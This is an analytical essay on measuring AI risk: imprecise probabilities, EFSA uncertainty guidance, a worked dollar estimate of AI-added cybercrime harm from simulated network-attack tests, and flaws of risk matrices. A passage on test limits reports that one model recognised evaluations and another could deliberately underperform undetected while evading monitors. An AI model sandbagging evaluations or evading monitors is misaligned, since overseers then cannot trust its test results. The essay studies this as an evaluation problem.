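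The width of the range is a natural measure of weight. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's version of this idea and uses it to answer a puzzle from Karl Popper. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may give heads a probability of 50%, and still give it 50% after a million tosses, half of which came up heads, so they seem to have learned nothing from the tosses. With imprecise probabilities, the range starts wide and narrows to almost exactly 50%.

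However, the range can widen even as the weight of evidence grows. If a second, equally credible model of system B gave a risk of 20%, an analyst might extend the range to include it, though Keynes would say that the weight had increased. The range can also be narrow when the evidence is thin. If M contains only the three little-tested distributions above, Beta(5, 95), Beta(0.5, 9.5) and Beta(0.1, 1.9), then the probability of harm this year is exactly 5%, but after one harmful year the probability for the following year ranges from 5.9% to 36.7%. A label that gave only this year's range would not show that spread.

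A common objection is that imprecise probabilities leave choices undecided. System B's expected harm ranges from $5,000 to $5 million, which doesn't show whether it exceeds a limit of $0.9 million. Defenders reply that the evidence doesn't show this either. They think the regulator should know that the decision depends on how cautious to be, and should not let an average of three guesses settle it. The regulator still needs a further rule, such as going by the worst case, and the proposed rules give different answers. The problem does not arise if the whole range lies on one side of the limit.

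Critics also ask where the bounds come from. Someone who cannot justify an estimate of 1% may find it no easier to justify two numbers, such as 0.01% and 10%. A wide range does make a weaker claim, and an analyst can move the bounds to see whether the tier changes. But this only partly answers the objection, because under a cautious rule system B's tier depends entirely on the upper bound, and that choice can be as arbitrary as a single estimate. An upper bound of 2% gives $1 million, which is over the limit, while 1.5% gives $750,000, which is under it.

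An analyst also cannot avoid judgement by making the set M as large as possible. If M includes every distribution, no finite amount of testing will shift some of them, and the range will stay at 0 to 100%. To learn anything, the analyst has to use judgement to rule some distributions out.

### A regulator's adviser that insists on numbers

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, follows the Bayesian view in practice. Since 2018 it has required every scientific assessment to address uncertainty. The instructions are in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), and the reasoning behind them is in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). Assessors should put a probability on the combined effect of as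 many sources of uncertainty as they can, but they do not have to quantify each source separately.

Most of the reasons for giving a probability are problems with using words instead. Readers interpret the same word differently, and experts can agree on a word without noticing that they disagree about the probability. Words such as "negligible" also mix judgements about how probable a harm is and whether it is acceptable, and only the first is the assessors' job. If the estimated exposure is 10 and the estimated safe dose is 20, the decision-maker needs to know how likely it is that the true exposure exceeds the true safe dose. If the assessors do not say, the decision-maker has to guess, with less knowledge of the evidence than the assessors have. Anthropic's readers have to make much the same guess when it moves from "very low" to "low".

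EFSA allows assessors to give a range for a probability, and they can often calculate with such ranges. In one of the guidance's examples, experts judge that the concentration of a substance has less than a 10% chance of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and that consumption of the food has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2 kg a day. Intake can exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of these happens, so the probability is less than 15%. This holds however the two quantities are related, which would be useful in AI safety, where analysts often have little idea whether one safeguard will fail when another does. The guidance describes this method as a special case of imprecise probability. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* discourages giving a range for the quantity itself, such as "1 to 5 mg a day", without a probability, because the range then has no defined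 meaning.

Benford and colleagues answer those who follow Knight in saying that some uncertainty cannot be quantified by arguing that Knight himself recognised subjective probability as an option. They would assign a probability only if the question is well defined, meaning that some study could settle it at least in principle, and there is some relevant evidence. Without any evidence, assessors can neither give a probability nor draw a scientific conclusion.

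Assessors may still be unable to quantify some uncertainties. For each one, they describe what it affects, what causes it, why they could not quantify it and what they have assumed about it. They must not call it "minor" or "unlikely". Benford and colleagues reason that anyone who can use such a word has some idea of the size of the effect, and should include the uncertainty in the probability. The published probability is then conditional on the stated assumptions. If assessors state none, they usually end up assuming that whatever they left out has no effect.

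EFSA also has a method for yes-or-no conclusions, which are close to what a tier requires. Decision-makers agree beforehand on a probability near enough to 0% or 100% to count as "practical certainty". If the assessment doesn't reach it, the assessors report that they cannot conclude. Suppose an AI regulator counted a system as practically certain to be safe if its chance of a serious incident was below 1%. System B, at 0.01% to 10%, would get "cannot conclude" instead of a tier. None of the AI frameworks' thresholds allows for that outcome, although it describes system B's situation better than any tier does.

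In practice, the numbers can be fairly imprecise. A 2021 study of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, followed the guidance. According to the *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, the working group agreed on its probability ranges by consensus, not by precise calculation. That is a reasonable method, but a consensus range can hide disagreement almost as well as a word can. Its value also depends on how well the experts judge probabilities. Forecasters can check this when outcomes are frequent, as with ordinary fraud, but hardly at all for a catastrophe that has never happened.

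### Harms nobody has listed

Stirling has objected that people cannot assign probabilities unless they can specify all the possibilities. Benford and colleagues disagree, arguing that an assessor can give a probability to one well-defined answer without knowing all the alternatives. For example, a forecaster could put a 0.5% probability on an AI system contributing to more than $1 billion of damage next year by any route, including routes nobody has thought of.

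This is a good reply, but it solves the wording problem more than the evidence problem, because the forecaster knows something about the listed routes and nothing about the others. Benford and colleagues warn that people tend to underestimate alternatives when they are lumped together. They also accept that an uncertainty analysis cannot include unknown unknowns, and that all scientific advice depends on assumptions about them.

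*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell, Mallick and Westray, proposes to address the problem by making the list longer. It divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". An event can move from unknown to imagined, and from imagined to observed, but it cannot move back.

The procedure is modeled on an existing one for terrorism. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed catastrophe scenario and ask underwriters to estimate its probability and the damage it would cause. The agency would combine their answers with data on real incidents, publish the scenario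 and the new estimate, and then repeat the process with another scenario.

The loss model comes from insurance. Catastrophes of each type arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a loss of random size with average ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Slow, steady losses are in the full model too, but the procedure deliberately ignores them, so a gradual decline in the quality of public information would not count. The "process-knowable risk estimate" adds up the observed and imagined catastrophes:

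estimate = (λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events)

Suppose an AI system contributes to two incidents a year that cost $10 million each on average, for $20 million a year. Underwriters also study a story in which it helps criminals shut down a national payment system, and give this a 1% yearly chance and a cost of $5 billion, for another $50 million. The estimate is $70 million. Now take an analyst who does no organised speculation, and who notices an imagined risk with probability π. On average this analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

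(1 − π) × λ × ξ

for the imagined events. If π is 20%, the shortfall is $40 million, and the analyst arrives at $30 million. The model shows that such an analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary, and that organised speculation helps most in the early rounds, before others have begun to notice the same risks. More detailed stories help by reducing the underwriters' errors, though they cost more to write.

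These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The model measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk, and assumes that the analyst cannot do better than the underwriters on imagined events. It also assumes that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate vivid disasters, more stories could make the estimate worse. Carpenter and colleagues consider this case and find that an analyst who ignores the story may do better by avoiding a false alarm. Their safeguard is to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can judge a frightening story to be very improbable. That seems sensible, but it works only if the underwriters are sceptical.

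The procedure reduces part of the original problem, since each newly imagined harm can be added to the sum of expected harms. Many missing harms are probably easy to imagine once someone has the job of looking for them. Anthropic overlooked the possibility that its bioweapon filters might not be running on its contractors' chats, and a team asked to list ways the filters could fail could well have thought of it.

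But the estimate leaves out everything that remains unknown. *Dark Speculation* takes this remainder as given and does not try to measure it. Each story removes one event from the unknown group, but nobody knows how many are left or how bad they are, and new ones may appear as AI systems change. An agency could track how often its writers come up with something new, but a falling rate might only mean that they have run out of ideas. A misaligned AI system might even favour harms not on the published list. People who have worked through a hundred disasters may also think they have covered the possibilities, and so be less likely than someone who has worked through none to assume that the unknown risk is large.

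If developers calculate expected harm by summing over the types of catastrophe they imagine, each new type can only add to the total. A developer that spends a year imagining catastrophes will therefore tend to report a higher expected harm than one that spends a week, even if their systems are identical. A regulator using these estimates to assign tiers would have to give every developer the same scenarios, or the most careful developers would end up in the highest tiers.

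## From a test result to an estimate of harm: a worked cyber case

Cybercrime is common enough to provide real data for at least some of the inputs to an estimate of an AI system's expected harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from how often a model completes a simulated attack on a company network and estimate the harm it would add worldwide in a year. They offer the numbers as an illustration and warn against using them to decide whether to release a model. But they publish every input, so a reader can trace each result back to the evidence, if any, behind it.

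### Ten runs on a simulated network

The simulation, The Last Ones, comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A model gets up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text it reads and writes) to complete the attack's 32 steps without human help. No model from before 2026 finished. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

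Even these counts vary somewhat with the source and the model version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5 three successes, while Anterola and colleagues report two, a figure taken from OpenAI's report on the model. AISI also explains that Mythos Preview's six successes came from a newer version of the model, and that an earlier version had three.

The larger problem is sampling error. The standard exact method, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised, gives a 95% interval for the true success rate. For k successes in n runs, the ends of the interval are the rates at which

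probability of k or more successes = 2.5% (lower end)

probability of k or fewer successes = 2.5% (upper end)

If there are no successes, the lower end is simply zero.

| Result | Estimated success rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5, OpenAI's count) | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5, AISI's count) | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 60% | 26% to 88% |

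The intervals for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If the two models were equally good and had eight successes in twenty runs between them, a gap of four or more would occur about 17% of the time. Ten runs each are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better at this test.

A few failures in a row don't show that a model's success rate is close to zero. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail ten times in a row about one time in forty. Anterola and colleagues list success rates "below 5%" for several models that failed all of their 10 or 15 runs, but it would take 72 straight failures to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%. The rates may well be that low, since those models completed only a third to a half of the steps on average, but the count of completed attacks doesn't establish it.

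Newer models far exceed these results. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives an interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the one unsuccessful run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Anterola and colleagues' July harm estimates use the April results, so they describe models that are no longer the strongest.

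### A trigger that one success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold that every developer would share. A model crosses it, and needs stronger safeguards, when the lower end of the interval for its rate of completing The Last Ones is above zero, with the number of runs and the token budget fixed in advance. They use the interval to keep a single noisy result from deciding the matter.

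The interval adds no protection here. A model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, so one success is enough to rule out zero. For one success in n runs, the lower end is the value of p that solves

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025

This gives about 0.25% for ten runs and 0.025% for a hundred. The percentage shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so the rule amounts to "at least one success", which is the case it was meant to guard against.

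The number of runs matters much more than the interval. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A model with a true rate of 20% has an 11% chance of not crossing it in ten runs. Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a developer from ending the tests early because the model has not yet crossed the threshold. But the proposal does not specify a number, and a developer that wants a lower tier has a reason to choose a small one.

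One fix would be to require the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, which takes three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would then meet the threshold on AISI's count but not on OpenAI's. Anterola and colleagues considered a cut-off like 5% and rejected it because somebody would have to defend the number. That objection is fair, but requiring one success is also a choice.

A single success may be a good reason to act, because it shows that the model can complete the attack at least sometimes. But the test may have been faulty. Having a second team repeat the run would give some protection against this, which an exact interval does not.

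Under the shared rule, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have needed stronger safeguards in April. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its High tier and added safeguards. Mythos Preview scored higher, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The justification for the rule is the jump from no completed attacks to some, so errors in the dollar estimates would not undermine it.

### From success rate to dollars

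The harm model divides cybercrime into ten kinds of attack. For each kind,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

summed over the ten kinds. The authors then multiply by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model.

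Take ransom attacks on large companies. The model starts with 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at an average cost of $4 million, for a baseline of $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that a publicly available Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, and that these would succeed 60% of the time, as in the simulation:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The original 50,000 attempts cancel out in the subtraction because the estimate makes the substantial assumption that the model would not change the harm they cause. If the criminals behind those attempts also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the estimate would increase by another $20 billion.

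Across all ten kinds, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. About $49.65 billion of that comes from high-volume crime that needs little skill, such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Intrusions into large companies add $18 billion, and attacks at the level of elite groups or states add $0.25 billion.

The simulation affects only the $18 billion. With GPT-5.5's 20% in place of the 60%, the total falls to $55.9 billion. For a model that failed every run, it would still be $49.9 billion, about fifty times the paper's benchmark of $1 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of the original estimate therefore does not depend on the test result.

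More runs would do little to narrow the estimate. Varying the Mythos Preview result across its whole interval, 26% to 88%, gives a total of about $58 billion to $76 billion. Uncertainty about the baseline alone gives a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

Whether to use the 60% at all is also open to question. The paper also estimates the same success rate by multiplying expert estimates for each stage of a similar attack, which gives 8.4%. It calls the sevenfold gap an open modelling question and leaves the 8.4% out of its totals. Part of the gap arises because the simulation begins with the attacker inside the network, but removing the stage of gaining access from the second estimate raises it only to about 14%. With 8.4%, intrusions into large companies would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

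### Where the inputs come from

The best-supported input is the baseline, which Anterola and colleagues take from *Global cybercrime damages* (2026). In that paper, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti surveyed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and figures for global spending on security. They estimated damages of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. The FBI's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion, from 859,532 complaints, is a lower bound because it covers only reported losses.

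The harm model treats the baseline as a world without AI, but the $500 billion probably already includes some harm from AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month of early 2025.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime | $500 billion ($100 billion to $1 trillion) | Surveys and spending data |
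| Success in the simulation | 6 of 10 | AISI's tests |
| Success against real large companies | 60% | Assumed equal to success in the simulation |
| Division of the baseline among ten kinds of attack | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Chosen to add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Chosen |
| Success of extra attempts of other kinds | 0.1% to 30% | Chosen |
| Share of the harm that remains under each type of release | 0% to 200% | Chosen |

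Anterola and colleagues openly label the chosen values as their own. They also point out that the ten baseline figures are not independent. Anyone who raises one has to lower another to keep the total at $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill crime is a result of how they divided the total, not a finding about criminals. A reviewer could go further and score each input for how it was produced, as pedigree methods do.

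### Public access and restricted access

The authors borrow their benchmark of $1 billion a year from SB 53's limit for a single incident, and use it only as an order of magnitude. They compare it with the added harm under five types of release, at the low, central and high baselines:

| Release | Share of public-access harm (chosen) | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
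|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 200% | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 100% | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
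| The developer's staff only | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The added harm from public access exceeds the benchmark at every baseline. Even if the FBI's $16.6 billion figure covered all cybercrime losses, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion, still above the benchmark. The paper makes a strong claim only for this conclusion.

The conclusion still depends on the chosen values, because the table varies only the baseline. But for it to fail, those values would have to overstate the effect of AI nearly fourteenfold at the lowest baseline and 68-fold at the central one. The most likely reason for such an error is that AI also helps defenders, which the calculation ignores. If defenders' AI cancelled all the added harm from high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain at the central baseline, so the conclusion would fail only if AI also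 did a great deal to protect large companies from intrusion.

The conclusion is also robust because the benchmark is low. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, and a lot of ordinary software might make cybercrime 0.2% worse. A regulator learns that the harm from a publicly released Mythos Preview would probably exceed the benchmark, but not whether the model is much more dangerous than products already on sale.

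To get from $67.9 billion to $1 billion by restricting access, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The figure is about 7% at the low baseline and 0.7% at the high one. The paper's values for vetted customers work out at about 0.5% overall, so restricted access does meet the target at all three baselines.

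Nobody measured those values, though. Anterola and colleagues assume that 0.9% of the harm from gangs that break into large companies remains after vetting. If 5% remained, perhaps because gangs used front companies or stolen accounts, the total at the central baseline would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion, and the verdict would reverse. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would have to measure how often identity checks, monitoring and refusals fail.

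Downloadable weights get the highest factor. How much this matters depends on how capable such models are. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights that month, performed significantly below the strongest models on The Last Ones. This finding would change the harm estimate little, because a weaker model's estimate would still include most of the $49.9 billion from other crime, and that amount would then be doubled for its open weights.

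### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and declined to produce an estimate because they found no usable values for the formula's inputs. The number of sophisticated attacks per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often one succeeds from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can supply probabilities for each stage, but there is no record of attacks to check them against.

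They also wanted a test comparable to The Last Ones that the best models had not already mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole process, but no biological test met all three conditions. The closest was a set of trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's scores on laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 improved scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just under the twofold level that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

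Declining was probably right, and it resembles the "cannot conclude" that EFSA allows its assessors. But it raises the question of why the cyber estimate deserved publication when the authors chose so many of its inputs. They answer that better data can correct a cyber estimate. Insurers have claims, police have complaints, and new laws require companies to report incidents. That is a good reason to build the model, but not a reason to trust the estimate until someone has made the corrections.

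### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview accounts for chance variation in ten runs under one set of conditions. The success rate would be different under other conditions, and more runs under the original conditions would not show what it would be.

The token budget is one such condition. Performance on The Last Ones improved by up to 59% as the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, and AISI expects further gains from larger budgets. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million so that results are comparable, but criminals can set their own. The cost may not deter them much, since Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the computing for that model's fastest success on Zero Energy cost $50.

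Testers may also fail to draw out a model's best performance, a problem researchers discuss as elicitation. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, software that runs around a model and helps it work, then closed the gap. A regulator who assigned tiers from the first ranking would have put 17 models too low.

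Real defenders would lower the success rate. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. In The Last Ones, the model also starts with a foothold. Zero Energy is harder, but Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching there either, and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that public users would face. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence that the model can attack an unwatched network, but much weaker evidence about what a criminal using the public version could do to a well-run bank.

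The most awkward omission is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November system card, its technical report on the model, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Recognising a test need not lead to worse results, but a model could hold back. When OpenAI pushed the earlier GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

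More runs make this problem worse. If a model failed 1,000 runs on purpose, the exact interval would be 0% to 0.4%, which would look like strong evidence of safety. The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to succeed in a test as in use, and repeating the test cannot check that assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability.

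Holding back cannot have lowered a score of 12 of 12. But test recognition could inflate a score, because a model that knows a network is simulated may be willing to attack it when it would refuse to attack a real one. Anyone who wants to correct for test recognition first has to work out whether it raised or lowered the score.

### The case for modelling anyway

Even if a developer skips the dollar estimate and sets its tier by the test alone, its capability threshold depends on a judgement about harm, which is usually unwritten.

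Several groups have argued for writing down the steps from a test result to an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues follow *A methodology for quantitative AI risk modeling* (2025), by Murray and others, which starts with scenarios, models each one, sets a baseline, chooses a test that indicates capability, estimates what AI adds, and calculates a total. The method gives each input a range and repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible harms. Anterola and colleagues have left that step for later, so their estimate of $67.9 billion is a single figure, and they publish no probability that the true figure is below $1 billion.

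*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each quantity has a probability that depends on the quantities feeding into it. A network for phishing might link a model's skill at writing messages to the share of people they deceive, and that share to the money lost. When a new survey changes one probability, the rest update. Such networks would also help with a weakness of the cyber case. It treats its ten kinds of attack as separate, but passwords stolen in one kind often make another possible, so adding up the harm from each can count the same harm twice.

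The third proposal adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight, where engineers trace the sequences of failures that could end in disaster and estimate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) concedes that the method fits AI poorly. Engineers can divide a power station into parts with known failure rates, but they cannot do that with a neural network, which may also fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper asks assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, because one false assumption can invalidate a whole assessment.

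The cyber case shows what such records add to a bare test result of "6 of 10". A critic who thinks that defenders' AI will prevent half of the added high-volume crime can change that one input, and the total falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. Another who distrusts the 60% can substitute 8.4% and get $52.4 billion. Neither change affects the verdict on public access, so these disagreements need not delay a decision. The verdict on restricted access does depend on how well vetting works, which suggests that a regulator with a limited budget should pay for an audit of vetting before another hundred runs of the simulation.

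Changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens if several are wrong in the same direction, which is more likely when the same few people chose them all. Adjusting the existing inputs also can't reveal a kind of attack that the model leaves out. People may also repeat the total without the assumptions, and the paper prints it as "$67.90 billion", which looks more precise than those assumptions justify.

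Wisakanto and colleagues would avoid that impression by estimating likelihood and severity only in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The harm from public access would then be "$10 billion to $100 billion a year", which is about as precise as the evidence allows. The high-baseline estimate of $135.8 billion is above even this band. Choosing a tier when a range crosses a boundary is a separate decision that cannot be settled by the harm model.

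## Risk matrices and the errors that tiers share with them

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands. This leads almost directly to a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk rating to each combination of a likelihood band and a severity band. The EU Code accepts a matrix as a way to express a risk estimate, and Caputo and colleagues suggest using one to sort AI systems into tiers wherever developers can estimate both likelihood and severity.

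Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes the usual way to build and use a risk matrix. An organisation draws a grid with four or five bands on each side and colours the cells from green (little or no risk) through yellow and orange to red. Experts then choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each thing that could go wrong, and the cell where the two bands meet is its rating. Many organisations also put a score in each cell. In one US Army matrix, the scores equal 0.4 times a likelihood rank plus 0.6 times a severity rank, and Wall found no explanation for these weights.

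Caputo and colleagues would accept a 1% chance of serious harm but not a 5% chance, and an 85% chance of minor harm but not a 95% chance. These bands are one way to get all four verdicts:

| | Under 3% | 3% to 90% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious harm** | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| **Minor harm** | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The matrix has an advantage over a single limit on expected harm because it can give all four verdicts at any price, while the limit gives them only at some prices. The matrix can do this because its designer rates each cell separately. A regulator can therefore use the ratings to express how much it wants to avoid serious harm, over and above the cost. Wall argues that the colours are meaningless unless the decision-maker chooses them.

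### How a matrix can rank risks backwards

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) describes four mathematical faults in risk matrices. One is poor resolution, because a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

Suppose an analyst using a two-by-two matrix scores probability and severity from 0 to 1, then rates a risk high if both scores are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. Two risks in the same cell get the same rating even if one is many times larger, which Cox calls range compression. A medium risk may also be larger or smaller than a low or a high one. The analyst can therefore be sure from the ratings which of two risks is larger only if one is low and the other is high. If risks are spread evenly over the matrix, that is true of one pair in eight (2 × ¼ × ¼).

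A matrix can also rank risks backwards. Suppose that the more probable harms are the less severe ones, so that probability plus severity always equals 0.75:

| Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every risk in the low cell has a product between 0.125 and 0.141, and every risk in a medium cell has a product below 0.125. Whenever two ratings differ, the higher one therefore belongs to the smaller risk. If the risks spread evenly along this line, someone who follows the matrix and tosses a coin to break ties will order 28% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin for every pair.

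Cox describes risk matrices as "worse than useless" when severity falls as probability rises. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox says that matrices can be very useful when the two rise together, but that the opposite pattern may be common. It probably is common in AI risk, where petty fraud happens constantly and an attack on a national payment system would be rare.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two machines rated under a US military standard. One spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the ten-pound spill gets the higher risk rating because it is more severe. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. In the cyber case, a matrix that rated severity per incident could easily make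 the same error and put attacks by elite groups or states above high-volume crime, even though high-volume crime accounts for $49.65 billion of the added harm and the elite attacks for only $0.25 billion.

The third fault Cox finds is that the ratings are a poor guide to spending. They show how large a risk is but not how much of it a given sum would remove. Talbot (2017) gives an example in *What's right with risk matrices?*, a defence of matrices. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen is a low risk, but a plumber costs so little that the office should fix it anyway.

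The inputs are also ambiguous. Someone who slips on the wet kitchen floor will probably get a bruise but could die, so one assessor may rate the severity as minor and another as extreme. Talbot would list the bruise and the death as separate risks. That works for kitchen floors because there are records of how often people die from falls. For an AI system whose harm could range from zero to billions of dollars, splitting the risk requires a probability for each level of harm, and assessors usually lack those probabilities.

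### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox also worked out what a matrix would need in order to be minimally trustworthy. A post on a management blog, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, explains the three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk with the top rating has a larger product than every risk with the lowest rating.
- Betweenness: raising probability and severity together cannot take a risk straight from the lowest rating to the top one, without passing through a rating in between.
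- Consistent colouring: risks with equal products get equal ratings. No grid can fully achieve this, because risks with equal products lie on a curve and cells have straight edges, so Cox requires it only for the top and lowest ratings.

These conditions rule out many matrices. For example, a cell with the top rating cannot share an edge with a cell that has the lowest rating, so a consistent matrix needs at least three ratings, and the matrix above has only two. If "serious" starts at $10 million, that matrix accepts an 89% chance of a $9 million loss, with an expected harm of about $8 million, and rejects a 4% chance of an $11 million loss, with an expected harm of $0.44 million. A matrix with the four labels that Caputo and colleagues suggest elsewhere (acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable) could avoid this.

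The top rating also cannot appear in the lowest band of either scale if that band goes down to zero. The matrix above breaks this rule too, since it would reject a 95% chance of losing one dollar.

If a three-by-three matrix has equal bands and three ratings, only one arrangement meets all the conditions:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Red |
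| **Medium likelihood** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | Green | Green | Green |

This result is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes, because a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome gets the lowest rating. Narrower probability bands limit the problem to much rarer events. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) uses the bands of Britain's National Risk Register, which start with probabilities below 0.2% and go up in fivefold steps. Even so, a regulator might want to give the top rating to a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills millions, which falls in the lowest of these bands.

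Bands that go up in equal multiples also limit how wrong a ranking can be. Suppose each likelihood and severity band covers a tenfold range, and an analyst numbers the bands in order and rates each risk by adding its two band numbers. A lower-rated risk can still be up to ten times larger than a higher-rated one, but no more than that unless one of them falls in an open-ended band at the top or bottom of a scale.

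### Thirty petroleum papers

People who design matrices often ignore these conditions. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They searched a database of petroleum papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. From those 407, they kept the 68 that both recommended matrices as best practice and showed one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

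In most of these papers, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. A higher score meant a more probable or more severe harm in 25 of the papers, while a lower score did in the other five.

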